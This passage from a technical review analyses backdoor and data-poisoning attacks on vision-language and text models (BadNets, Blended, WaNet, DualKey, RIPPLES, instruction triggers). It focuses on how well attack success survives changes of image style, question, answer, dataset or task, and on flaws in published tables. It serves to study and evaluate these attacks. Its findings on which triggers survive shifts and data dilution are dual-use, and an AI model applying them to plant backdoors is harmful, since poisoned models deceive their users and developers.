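| Target output without the trigger | 5 (0.5%) | 100 (10.0%) |
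| Difference in points | 94.5 | 30.0 |

The raw ratio, which is the same as ASR-G when an attack gets weaker, is 400/950 = 0.42. To see how far it might vary with a different sample of pictures, the tester works with its logarithm, because a ratio can't fall below zero and its errors are lopsided. With $p_s=0.40$ for the shifted domain, $p_o=0.95$ for the original one and *n* = 1,000, the standard error of the logarithm is

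$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1-p_s}{n\,p_s}+\frac{1-p_o}{n\,p_o}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.60}{400}+\frac{0.05}{950}}=0.0394$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.0772 on the logarithmic scale, in each direction. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by $e^{0.0772}=1.080$ converts this back to the original scale, giving an interval of about 0.39 to 0.45.

Next, the tester subtracts the background rate from each ASR:

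$$R=\frac{0.400-0.100}{0.950-0.005}=\frac{0.300}{0.945}=0.32$$

The interval is wider now because all four rates are uncertain. The variance of a rate *p* is $p(1-p)/n$, and the variances of two independent rates add up when one is subtracted from the other. The standard errors are 0.0182 for the numerator and 0.0072 for the denominator, so

$$SE=\sqrt{\left(\frac{0.0182}{0.300}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.0072}{0.945}\right)^2}=0.061$$

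This gives an interval of about 0.28 to 0.36. The corrected ratio of 0.32 is well outside the raw interval of 0.39 to 0.45. Testing 100,000 pictures instead of 1,000 would narrow the raw interval but leave it centred on roughly 0.42, because a larger sample doesn't remove the background.

Subtraction gives the share of all pictures on which the trigger added the target output. A tester may prefer the share among pictures that did not already get that output without the trigger. If every background hit is also a hit when triggered, this share is 300 out of 900 in the shifted domain and 945 out of 995 in the original one, and the ratio is 0.35. Either figure is defensible, as long as the tester states which one was used.

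A clean model allows another correction. Suppose one trained on the same data without poison gives the target output on 10% of shifted pictures without the trigger and 12% with it. The trigger then raises the rate by 2 points even without a backdoor, so the backdoor accounts for 28 of the 30 points. Subtracting both the 10% and the 12% from the ASR of 40% would be wrong, because it would subtract the genuine bananas twice.

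### Paired pictures

The formulas above assume that each condition has its own pictures, but most real tests reuse pictures across conditions. Liang and colleagues tested every model on the same photographs, and a restyled test set would contain a copy of each original. Outcomes on the same picture tend to be correlated, since a model will probably mention bananas when captioning a picture of a banana stall, with or without the trigger.

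The bootstrap accounts for this without a new formula. The tester puts all the outcomes for each picture in one row, draws 1,000 rows at random with replacement, and calculates the corrected ratio from that sample. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. If the tester asks several questions about each picture, all their outcomes should stay in that picture's row.

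Pairing usually makes the estimate more precise. If the tester in the invented example had used the same pictures with and without the trigger, and every background hit had also been a hit with the trigger, the interval for the corrected ratio would have shrunk from 0.28–0.36 to about 0.29–0.35, even with different pictures in the two domains.

### Variation between training runs

All these intervals account only for the variation from testing the same trained models on other pictures from the same domains. Poisoning a different 5% of the examples, or shuffling them differently during training, would produce a different model with a different ASR, and testing on more pictures does not measure that variation.

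Variation between training runs could easily be the larger source of error. As another invented example, suppose the tester repeats the training on shifted data with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, and gets success rates of 12%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 68%. The mean is still 40%, but the standard deviation between runs is 22.5 points, so the 95% interval for the mean is about 12% to 68%. The interval from the middle run alone, tested on 1,000 pictures, would have been 37% to 43%.

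Results probably vary most between training runs when a model has only just enough poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. WaNet failed at a poisoning rate of 1% and mostly worked at 5%, so at some rate in between, a small difference in training may decide whether the attack works. The variation also depends on which examples are poisoned. In Lee and colleagues' code-repair experiments, their selection method reduced the standard deviation between runs by up to a factor of six compared with random selection. A tester therefore can't assume that the variation measured for one attack applies to others.

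Every cell in the comparison needs several runs, including the reference, because an unrepresentative reference run distorts every ratio that depends on it. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* uses five seeds per experiment and reports means and standard deviations. Liang and colleagues' tables give one number per cell, with no interval or measure of variation between runs. A collapse as large as BadNets' is probably not due to random variation in training, but a difference of 10 or 20 points between two attacks might be.

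### What to report

For each combination of training and test data, a study should give:

- the number of test inputs and the number of target outputs with the trigger, for each training run;
- the same counts for the poisoned model without the trigger, and for a clean model, trained on the same data without poison, with and without the trigger;
- the number of inputs left out because they already merited the target output, and the rule for leaving them out;
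- the FTR for at least one incomplete or wrong trigger, on both the poisoned and the clean model;
- clean performance;
- the raw and background-corrected ratios to the reference, with 95% intervals and the method behind them;
- the number of training runs, with the mean and standard deviation of their success rates.

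## Results when the images change

In their main image experiment, Liang and colleagues tried six attacks on OpenFlamingo with the two restyled training sets, at a poisoning rate of 5%. This gave twelve models, one for each pairing of attack and style, in addition to six reference models tuned on the original images. The test images were unaltered photographs from COCO and Flickr30K.

The table gives each ASR as a percentage, first on COCO and then on Flickr30K, with the published mean of the two ASR-G scores. The reference rates come from the 2024 version by Liang and colleagues.

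| Attack | Original images (reference) | Expressionism | Mean ASR-G | Realism | Mean ASR-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.82 / 99.80 | 99.20 / 98.70 | 0.99 | 98.42 / 96.90 | 0.98 |
| DualKey | 76.72 / 87.30 | 97.36 / 96.90 | 1.00 | 39.94 / 48.60 | 0.54 |
| LowFrequency | 90.52 / 94.60 | 51.48 / 59.20 | 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.10 | 0.01 |
| InputAware | 53.20 / 48.40 | 32.70 / 7.90 | 0.39 | 7.50 / 8.90 | 0.16 |
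| BadNets | 99.52 / 100.00 | 7.68 / 12.60 | 0.11 | 14.32 / 22.50 | 0.18 |
| WaNet | 70.22 / 81.30 | 0.84 / 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.01 |

Only Blended, which lays faint noise over the whole picture, worked almost every time after both styles, though restyling made it fail slightly more often. If COCO's test set has 5,000 pictures, the trigger failed on about 9 of them with the reference model, 40 after Expressionism and 79 after Realism.

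BadNets lost most of its success. Its remaining ASR of 7.68% on COCO is about 384 captions, roughly ten times as many as the real bananas in the dataset would explain. On Flickr30K, the patch still worked on one picture in eight after the change to Expressionism and on more than one in five after the change to Realism. An attacker with a single attempt would probably fail, but one who can submit ten pictures has a good chance that at least one works.

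WaNet had no measurable effect after either style change, and neither did LowFrequency after Realism. LowFrequency's 1.00% on COCO comes from about 50 captions, most of which probably describe real bananas, and its 0.10% on Flickr30K seems to come from a single caption. InputAware's mean of 0.39 after Expressionism is less informative than its separate scores, 0.61 on COCO and 0.16 on Flickr30K.

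Liang and colleagues conclude that Realism harms the attacks more than Expressionism does. This is clearly true of LowFrequency and DualKey, but BadNets did better after Realism than after Expressionism on both test sets, and InputAware did slightly better on one. Caption quality doesn't explain the differences between attacks, since all twelve models have CIDEr scores between 81.77 and 84.01 on COCO.

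### LowFrequency and WaNet exchanged

LowFrequency's published score of 0.73 after Expressionism matches the score calculated from WaNet's reference rates instead of its own. The image results can't show whether WaNet was scored against LowFrequency's rates, because WaNet's 0.84% is about a hundredth of either reference and would give nearly the same score with both.

The 2024 results for rewritten answers can show it, because both attacks kept a high attack success rate (ASR) on those answers. The table uses the 2024 formula and the models trained on shortened answers.

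| Attack and test set | ASR | Published score | Score with its own reference | Score with the other attack's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowFrequency, COCO | 92.50% | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| LowFrequency, Flickr30K | 95.10% | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| WaNet, COCO | 93.98% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| WaNet, Flickr30K | 97.20% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The scores for lengthened answers fit the same pattern, so the swap goes both ways. Liang and colleagues may have read the wrong rows when calculating the scores, in which case LowFrequency's mean should be 0.60. Alternatively, the reference table may list the two attacks under each other's names, in which case 0.73 is correct and the printed reference rates are wrong.

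The evidence on this is mixed. As printed, both attacks improve when the poisoning rate doubles from 5% to 10%. If only the 5% figures had been swapped, WaNet's ASR on COCO would instead fall from 90.52% to 83.32%, which would be odd. This check could not detect a swap of entire rows. However, WaNet reached 83.18% and 88.28% on COCO when a fifth of the training images were restyled, and a reference of 90.52% would fit those figures better than 70.22% does. A wrong lookup seems somewhat more likely, but only the original result files could settle it. In either case, LowFrequency keeps more than half of its success after Expressionism.

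### The natural change from COCO to Flickr30K

Restyling does far more damage than switching between the two photograph collections, which roughly halves the CIDEr score but hardly affects BadNets or Blended. Liang and colleagues illustrate this stability with success rates of 97.62% on COCO and 99.50% on Flickr30K. They attribute these rates to Blended, but in the 2024 results they belong to BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10%. Blended's rates are 99.78% and 99.80%, so the error doesn't affect their argument.

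ASR was less stable for backdoors that were weak to begin with. At a poisoning rate of 1%, InputAware's ASR was 41.06% on COCO and 21.70% on Flickr30K, and DualKey's was 32.02% and 22.42%. BadNets's ASR rose from 75.22% to 86.70%. After training on expressionist images, InputAware's ASR differed by about 25 points between the two collections.

A ceiling effect would explain this. When a trigger works on nearly every picture, the model may respond to it much more strongly than is necessary to produce a banana, so a slightly weaker response still produces one. A trigger that works on 40% of pictures lacks this margin. A test of whether a mild shift matters should therefore include a low poisoning rate, since an attack that starts at 100% may hide the effect.

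### Noise, blur, brightness and snow

Liang and colleagues ran their check with ImageNet-C corruptions on three of the six attacks. In the supplement, they label the results ASR and give them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Corruption | Blended | InputAware | LowFrequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Snow | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Motion blur | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

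Blended ranks above the other two here, as it does in the restyling results, but this ranking doesn't depend on an image generator. The traces that Stable Diffusion leaves therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

No firmer conclusion is possible because the supplement doesn't specify whether the corruptions were applied to the training or test images. The missing measurement, $A_{os}$, requires corrupted test images.

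These figures also lack a baseline ASR on uncorrupted images. InputAware's four results are almost identical, although snow and motion blur change a picture in very different ways. Its ASR in this experiment may already have been about 0.23 before any corruption, in which case the corruptions did not reduce it. BadNets is not included, although it would have been the most informative attack to include because it did so badly after restyling.

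### Mixing restyled and original training images

BadNets and Blended are both static triggers, but restyling nearly disables one and hardly affects the other. Liang and colleagues investigated this by mixing restyled and original training images. The table gives the ASR on COCO in per cent, taken from the supplement and rounded to one decimal place. Each column head gives the percentage of training images that were restyled, so 98% means that 2% are original. The 0% column repeats the reference.

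| Attack and style | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Expressionism | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 92.6 | 87.6 | 7.7 |
| BadNets, Realism | 99.5 | 99.5 | 93.8 | 91.3 | 86.0 | 44.5 | 14.3 |
| Blended, Expressionism | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
| Blended, Realism | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| LowFrequency, Expressionism | 90.5 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 76.7 | 51.5 |
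| LowFrequency, Realism | 90.5 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 82.3 | 76.7 | 66.9 | 1.0 |
| WaNet, Expressionism | 70.2 | 83.2 | 45.2 | 11.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| WaNet, Realism | 70.2 | 88.3 | 67.1 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| InputAware, Expressionism | 53.2 | 55.1 | 13.5 | 23.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| InputAware, Realism | 53.2 | 54.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| DualKey, Expressionism | 76.7 | 1.2 | 30.1 | 55.8 | 64.0 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
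| DualKey, Realism | 76.7 | 29.1 | 16.9 | 91.2 | 60.0 | 1.2 | 39.9 |

BadNets has an ASR of 87.56% when 2% of the expressionist set is original images, but only 7.68% when there are none. LowFrequency has an even larger relative drop on Realism at the last step, from 66.90% to 1.00%. The collapse therefore depends on the training set having no original images. At a mixing ratio of 98%, BadNets would have an ASR-G of 0.88 on COCO, compared with the published 0.08 at 100%.

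The low BadNets scores of 0.11 and 0.18 apply to a victim who tunes only on the attacker's restyled pictures. Developers often merge data from several sources, and a merged set will usually contain some ordinary photographs, so the low scores are less reassuring than they seem.

General captioning ability doesn't explain the jump in attack success. The BadNets model scored 83.45 CIDEr on COCO with 80% expressionist images and 82.98 with 100%, so the two versions captioned clean photographs about equally well. Their attack success rates were 98.58% and 7.68%, respectively.

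Some entries for a mixing ratio of 20% may not be measurements. In the 2024 version, Liang and colleagues give 98.20% for BadNets and 94.24% for LowFrequency on the expressionist mixture. The supplement gives 99.52% and 90.52%, which are the same as the reference rates. The Realism entries changed in the same way, to 99.50% and 90.50%, while all the Flickr30K entries stayed the same. Someone may have copied the reference rates into the wrong column. The changes are too small to affect the comparison with 98% and 100%.

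### Whether the original images contained triggers

Liang and colleagues describe the source of the original images as "the unmodified LADD dataset used in baseline tuning". "Unmodified" may mean only that the images kept their style, or also that they carried no triggers. The two readings lead to different conclusions about the effect of the 2%.

One possibility is that the 5% poisoning rate applied to both parts of the mixture. At a mixing ratio of 98%, photographs with the patch would then make up 5% of 2%, or 0.1%, of the whole set. The experiment would no longer measure pure transfer, because the model would have been trained on a few examples of the kind used in the test. But in the reference experiment, BadNets had an ASR of only 0.66% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The shares at two other mixing ratios also match poisoning rates in the reference experiment, so those results can be compared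 too.

| Mixing ratio | Photographs with the patch, as a share of the whole set | ASR at that poisoning rate in the reference experiment | ASR in the expressionist mixture | ASR in the Realism mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.1% | 0.66% | 87.56% | 44.50% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 24.12% | 92.63% | 85.96% |
| 80% | 1% | 75.22% | 98.58% | 91.30% |

On this reading, the few triggered photographs alone produce an ASR of 0.66%, a full set of restyled pictures alone produces 7.68%, and the two together produce 87.56%. The model must have learned something about the patch from the restyled pictures, and the photographs let it apply this to the test images. That would support the view that the model learns the BadNets backdoor but the backdoor fails to transfer.

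With WaNet, by contrast, the restyled examples seem to add little, as one would expect if the model barely learns the warp from them. Its ASR was 0.74% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and only 0.98% for the mixture with 98% expressionist images. At a mixing ratio of 80%, the comparison is 0.70% against 11.40%.

If instead only the restyled pictures carried triggers, the model would never have seen the patch on a photograph, and adding a small number of clean photographs would have raised the ASR from 7.68% to 87.56%. This would be worse for defenders, because a victim who added their own trusted photographs to a suspicious set to dilute the poison would make the backdoor work better.

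Two more training runs at a mixing ratio of 98% would distinguish between these explanations, one with triggers only on the restyled pictures and one with triggers only on the originals. Neither would require new images. The results should also include the number of poisoned examples in each part, since "5%" is ambiguous in a mixture.

Liang and colleagues also poisoned a mixed training set of 350,000 examples, drawn from public collections and their own shifted data. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or about 700 examples, ASR on COCO was 99.48% for Blended, 81.32% for BadNets and 76.52% for LowFrequency, according to the supplement. At 1%, all three were above 96%. Including shifted data in a training set therefore doesn't by itself protect against these attacks. The result doesn't show how much of the success came from poisoned photographs, because we don't know how the triggers were distributed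 among the sources.

### DualKey's erratic results

DualKey's ASR on COCO jumps from one Realism mixture to the next, from 29% to 17%, 91%, 60%, 1% and 40%. A simple effect of domain shift would not produce this sequence. On Expressionism, the ASR mostly rises with the share of restyled images. This is hardly more plausible, because it would mean that replacing a fifth of the photographs nearly destroys the attack, while replacing all of them makes it stronger than it was on the originals.

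The large differences in DualKey's scores must come from the models themselves, not the choice of test images, because the same models respond to the trigger on both test sets. One model scored 91.20% on COCO and 95.20% on Flickr30K, while another scored 1.24% and 0.80%. The models most likely differ because of chance in training, or in optimising the image patch if that was repeated for each model.

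The contrast between DualKey's scores of 1.00 and 0.54 is weak evidence about the two styles. Liang and colleagues suggest that optimised triggers generalise poorly to Realism because it looks less like the original images. At a mixing ratio of 80%, however, DualKey did much better with Realism (91.20%) than with Expressionism (55.76%). Each figure comes from one model, and repeated runs at a single ratio would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

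A second difficulty with DualKey is that its trigger has two parts, an image patch and the word "Consider" at the start of the question, and restyling the images leaves the word unchanged. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of twelve attacks on two more recent models, tests each part alone. In one task, the backdoor makes the model describe the Mona Lisa whatever picture it receives. On LLaVA-1.5, DualKey succeeded 98.4% of the time with both parts, 97.0% with the word alone and 8.8% with the patch alone. In a task closer to the captioning experiment, where the model has to call a car a banana, the figures were 36.4%, 22.6% and 9.7%. A high DualKey score after restyling may therefore be due to the unchanged word rather than the patch.

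### Other models and newer ones

Liang and colleagues repeated part of the restyling experiment on Otter and BLIP-2. Blended scored 0.98 or 0.99 on both, as on OpenFlamingo. BadNets scored 0.15 and 0.19 on Otter, close to its results on OpenFlamingo, but this is only a partial replication because, according to the supplement, the two models use the same vision encoder and language model. On BLIP-2, which has different components, DualKey scored 0.09 and 0.04, although its ASR had been 99.92% with original images in the 2024 version.

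OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2 all date from 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated the restyling experiment on Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision or anything later, so it is unknown whether a patch learned from expressionist pictures would fail on those models too.

*BackdoorVLM* covers LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. Its main results come from matched data, but they still help in planning a cross-domain test. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, the Blended trigger made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer in 97.3% of cases, while the BadNets patch did so in none. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 64.3% for Blended and 5.2% for the patch. A cross-domain test of the patch at this poisoning rate would be pointless, because the attack almost never works even on matched data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, however, the patch succeeded in 99.3% of cases on LLaVA-1.5.

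Given that last figure, LLaVA is evidently not immune to backdoor attacks, although Liang and colleagues found that no attack exceeded 3.20% on it. They adjusted only about three million of its parameters, whereas the benchmark's experiment adjusted the whole language model and the layer that connects it to the vision encoder. The aims and patches also differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

Even when training and test data come from the same dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) can differ so much between datasets that the difference could be mistaken for an effect of changing domain. Zhong and colleagues attacked Qwen2-VL-7B with a white square at a random position, using 5 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. On questions about colour, the ASR was 78.54% on VQAv2 and 0.51% on GQA. The ASR of the Blended attack exceeded 99% on both.

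In a cross-domain test where the attacker uses GQA and the user uses VQAv2, the square would probably have an ASR-G close to zero simply because the model had hardly learned the backdoor. Success also varies with the model. In *MTAttack*, WaNet's matched ASR on Flickr30K is 83.9% for MiniGPT-v2 and 3.3% for LLaVA-1.5.

*ReShift* (2026) presents a backdoor that redirects a model's written reasoning, and its targets include a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The in-domain tests are A-OKVQA, which has questions about everyday pictures, and ScienceQA, which has school science questions. The out-of-domain tests are MMMU, which has university-level problems, and MathVista, which has mathematical figures. The paper reports a consistently higher attack success rate (ASR) on the out-of-domain tests than earlier attacks achieved there.

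This is a large and realistic shift, but the images, the questions and the required knowledge all change together, so a drop in ASR might have little to do with the images. A higher ASR than competing attacks also does not show how much of its original ASR an attack keeps. The result complements the restyling experiment, which changed only the images, but does not replace it.

### Physical triggers in changing scenes

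An object used as a trigger looks different from one image to the next, so the attack must tolerate some variation to work. *BEAT* (2025) attacks agents that use a vision-language model to act in an environment. In one of its simulated household environments, the trigger is a vase. The backdoor worked in examples where only part of the vase was visible and in others that contained several different-looking vases. These examples were selected, so they show that the backdoor can activate under such changes but not how often it does.

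*BadVLA* includes similar tests on models that control robots. Moving the trigger around the image barely changed the ASR, and a patch covering 1% of the image still worked, though less often than larger ones. Objects such as a red mug also triggered the backdoor reliably. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2020 that static triggers are vulnerable to changes in their position or appearance. The models and training methods are very different, so this tolerance probably depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor.

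Both studies mainly vary the trigger. To measure domain shift, a tester would keep the same object and change its surroundings, for example by comparing the ASR for a vase in familiar rooms with the ASR for the same vase in rooms absent from the training data. The rooms should also differ in lighting and clutter, because the Liang experiments suggest that a trigger can fail when the rest of the picture looks unfamiliar, even if the trigger has hardly changed.

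## Results when questions, answers or languages change

The attacker's questions, like the attacker's pictures, can differ from the user's, but the model is given answers only in training. When Liang and colleagues rewrote the training answers, the training and test inputs still matched. A low ASR after a change of answers therefore means that the model didn't learn the backdoor well from those answers, not that the trigger failed on unfamiliar inputs.

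### Rewritten questions

For the question shift, Liang and colleagues tried six text attacks on OpenFlamingo, each at a poisoning rate of 5%. They tuned one model per attack on lengthened questions and another on shortened ones. The table reproduces their Flickr30K results.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR, lengthened questions | ASR-G | ASR, shortened questions | ASR-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | Set phrase | 96.93% | 0.96 | 97.53% | 0.97 |
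| TextBadNets | Rare letter strings | 97.32% | 0.97 | 99.12% | 0.99 |
| TextBadNets\* | More letter strings | 97.98% | 0.98 | 99.45% | 0.99 |
| GCG | Odd characters | 99.12% | 0.99 | 99.91% | 1.00 |
| GCG\* | More odd characters | 100.00% | 1.00 | 100.00% | 1.00 |
| StyleBkd | Shakespearean style | 13.44% | 0.01 | 23.52% | 0.93 |

Five of the six attacks work almost every time after either change. Their ASR-G scores add little, because the reference ASRs must be close to 100%, which makes the ratio almost equal to the ASR. TextBadNets may not have lost any effectiveness. Its scores here imply a reference ASR of about 100%, but its scores in the experiment with rewritten answers imply about 97%. With a 97% reference, both of its ASR-G scores in the table would be 1.00.

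Rewriting the questions was a much gentler test than restyling the images. On Flickr30K, models trained on rewritten questions had CIDEr scores of 49.74 to 53.77, at least as good as most models trained on the original data, while those trained on restyled images scored 37.94 to 41.69. Every question in a captioning task asks for roughly the same thing, so a model can caption a picture well while ignoring how the question is worded. The trigger string is then the only part of the question that affects the answer. In a task with questions like "What colour is the bus?", the trigger would have to compete with words that the model needs.

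The question-shift test was also easier for the backdoors to pass because it used a poisoning rate of 5%. In the matched test at 0.5%, Liang and colleagues found an ASR of 4.78% for TextBadNets, 54.38% for its longer version, 51.28% for AddSent and over 99% for GCG. Repeating the question shift at 0.5% would show whether the first three become less effective when the model has learned them less thoroughly. The results at 5% show only that rewording generic questions doesn't disable a backdoor that the model has learned thoroughly.

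StyleBkd was already weak before the questions changed. Liang and colleagues point out that its Shakespearean rewriting alters a question by only 6.7 characters on average, so a triggered question looks much like an ordinary one. StyleBkd's reference ASR on Flickr30K is about 25%, so the printed score of 0.01 should be about 0.53.

Two other results support the correction. After training on one set of rewritten answers, StyleBkd had an ASR of 4.99% and a score of 0.19, which implies a reference of about 26%. The COCO scores for the question shift appear only in a graph, whose axis covers 0.50 to 0.55 and then skips to 0.95. The graph probably includes the lower range because StyleBkd scored about 0.5.

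With the corrected score, lengthening the questions roughly halved StyleBkd's success. Shortening them reduced it by less than two percentage points, which is within sampling error if the test set has 1,000 pictures. The larger loss is hard to interpret because StyleBkd's trigger is the question's own wording. The Shakespearean version of a long question differs from that of a short one, so the trigger changed along with the domain.

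### Rewritten answers

The two versions of the study differ on which results belong to the shortened answers and which to the lengthened ones, so the table calls the two training sets A and B. Set A is the shortened set in the 2024 version and the lengthened set in the 2025 supplement. The ASRs, first on COCO and then on Flickr30K, are from Liang and colleagues' 2024 version.

| Attack | Original answers (reference) | Set A | Set B |
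|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.52 / 100.00 | 98.68 / 99.70 | 94.82 / 99.10 |
| Blended | 99.82 / 99.80 | 99.86 / 99.80 | 99.74 / 99.60 |
| LowFrequency | 90.52 / 94.60 | 92.50 / 95.10 | 80.88 / 92.20 |
| WaNet | 70.22 / 81.30 | 93.98 / 97.20 | 90.66 / 96.20 |
| InputAware | 53.20 / 48.40 | 80.84 / 78.80 | 45.10 / 26.10 |
| DualKey | 76.72 / 87.30 | 2.20 / 1.40 | 95.46 / 98.60 |

In the 2025 paper, Liang and colleagues write that shifts in the answers "positively impact the generalizability of all attacks". The table doesn't support "all", because on COCO the ASR is above its reference in only six of the twelve cases, and one of those gains is 0.04 points.

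Some gains were large, though. InputAware gained almost 28 points on COCO with set A, and WaNet gained more than 20 with both sets. WaNet's gain is less certain because its reference rates may have been swapped with LowFrequency's. If so, LowFrequency gained about 22 points with set A and WaNet only 3. In either case, an attack that worked about 70% of the time with the original answers worked more than 90% of the time with set A, with the same pictures, questions and trigger. A defender who tested only the original answers would have underestimated it.

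DualKey is the clearest exception. With set A it succeeded on 2.20% of COCO pictures, or about 110 captions out of 5,000, and perhaps a third of those describe real bananas. The 2025 paper nevertheless names DualKey as an attack that generalizes considerably, and the supplement's table of answer results omits it. The failure must lie in training, since the test inputs were the same as in the reference experiment. It may also be due to chance, because DualKey's ASR on COCO ranged from 1% to 99% in the mixtures of original and restyled images, and the set A result comes from only one model. Three or four more training runs would show whether set A's answers prevent the model from learning the attack.

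According to Liang and colleagues, StyleBkd's ASR on Flickr30K fell from about 25% to 0.49% with one answer set and 4.99% with the other. The other text attacks stayed above 92% with both sets. InputAware gained a lot with set A but lost nearly half of its success on Flickr30K with set B, so its gain doesn't show that rewriting the answers helps in general.

### Which answers were short

Four attacks (Blended, LowFrequency, WaNet and InputAware) appear in both the 2024 table and the 2025 supplement's table. Their clean CIDEr scores on Flickr30K match to two decimal places but under opposite labels, so the conflict over labels doesn't come from a new experiment. InputAware's ASR, for example, is 78.8% for "summary" and 26.1% for "expansion" in the 2024 table, and these values are swapped in the supplement.

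The main text of the 2025 paper is consistent with the 2024 table, since it describes InputAware as improving notably with summary answers. The supplement's text attributes StyleBkd's 0.49% to summary answers, but its table lists that figure under expansion.

Clean performance is consistent with either set being the shortened one. On COCO, the set A models have CIDEr scores between 77.87 and 81.81, and the set B models between 85.41 and 88.48. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the detail that shortening removes, which would suggest that set A is the shortened one. But the human captions in COCO are short, so captions from a model that has learned to write much longer ones should resemble them less, and set A could therefore be the lengthened set. Counting the words in the models' captions would show which set is which.

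Any explanation that depends on the direction of the change is therefore unreliable. The supplement suggests that InputAware did badly because compressed answers weaken the link between the image trigger and the text. If the 26.1% belongs to the lengthened answers, that explanation doesn't apply. The study's attempt to explain the gains through image-text similarity scores is doubtful for the same reason, because it selects attacks by how they did on each answer set. The size of the effect doesn't depend on the labels. Changing only the training answers moved InputAware's ASR on COCO from 45% to 81%, and DualKey's from 2% to 95%.

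### Text classifiers poisoned with another collection

Experiments on text-only language models mostly use separately collected datasets instead of rewritten copies. Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT's weights using one dataset, then trained and tested the model on the victim's dataset, so the domain changes after the attacker's training.

The table compares three methods by label flip rate, which is the ASR on texts outside the target class. BadNet trains the model on poisoned texts. RIPPLe adds a penalty intended to stop the victim's training from undoing the backdoor, and RIPPLES also changes the model's initial representations of the trigger words. The triggers were rare two-letter words.

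| Victim's data | Attacker's data | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES | Untampered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Same | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.2% |
| | IMDb | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% | |
| | Yelp | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
| | Amazon | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
| OffensEval (toxic posts) | Same | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 7.3% |
| | Jigsaw | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% | |
| | Twitter | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% | |
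| Enron (spam) | Same | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% | 0.4% |
| | Lingspam | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% | |

The only backdoor that collapsed on film reviews came from IMDb, which also consists of film reviews, while those from restaurant and product reviews transferred perfectly. Similarity of subject was evidently a poor guide to survival. The IMDb model was also less accurate on clean reviews than an untampered model, at 83.1% against 92.9%. The simple method seems to have failed generally on that dataset, so the 14.5% is weak evidence that the trigger itself depends on the domain.

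In the spam experiments, the RIPPLES backdoor survived the change of data, but the filter became too inaccurate to use. RIPPLES flipped 57.8% of spam emails when the attacker had the victim's data and 60.5% when the attacker had Lingspam, so an ASR-G would be 1.00. The clean F1 score, which combines missed spam with false alarms, fell from 98.8 to 68.8. BadNet's 97% flip rate is even less meaningful, since its F1 score was 41.0 in both cases.

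The victim's training settings mattered more than the attacker's data. Kurita and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, so that the victim's training changed the weights more. The RIPPLES flip rate fell from 100% to 63.1% when the attacker and victim used the same data, and to between 50.0% and 55.8% when the attacker's data came from another collection. The new settings lowered the flip rate by about 37 points, and the change of domain lowered it by another 7 to 13. The second drop did not appear under the original settings, where every RIPPLES result was 100%.

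### From one task to another

The attacker's data may also come from a different task. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, poisoned only the instructions in a training set, leaving the texts and their correct labels unchanged. The trigger is a whole instruction, such as an unusual way of asking whether a film review is positive. On FLAN-T5, a family of models tuned to follow instructions, their best attack had an average ASR of 95.36% over four classification datasets, compared with 45.97% for the best attack that altered the texts instead.

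Only one of the two reported kinds of transfer tests whether a backdoor survives a change of task. In the other, "instruction transfer", the attacker writes an instruction for film reviews and uses it to poison three other datasets. The model trains on poisoned examples from each of these datasets, so the result shows that the attacker can reuse the trigger, not that the backdoor survives.

Xu and colleagues test "poison transfer" by training a model on one poisoned dataset and testing it on 15 datasets it hasn't seen, which cover six kinds of task. They count a success when the model gives the target label from the original task, whatever the new task's labels are. For example, one new task is natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. If the backdoor makes the model answer "yes" to film reviews, a "yes" about two unrelated sentences also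 counts. They report high success rates and conclude that the instruction alone can determine the answer.

This count especially needs a control that runs the same triggered inputs through an untampered model, to show how much of the transfer is ordinary instruction following. Many inference questions have "yes" as a possible answer, so an untampered model will often give it. The triggered input also seems to carry the film-review instruction in place of the proper one, and a model that follows it will tend to use film-review labels. TREC, a dataset of question types, is a better test because its target label is "Abbreviation". Few models without a backdoor would give that label to a pair of sentences, although an instruction that asks for question types could still prompt it.

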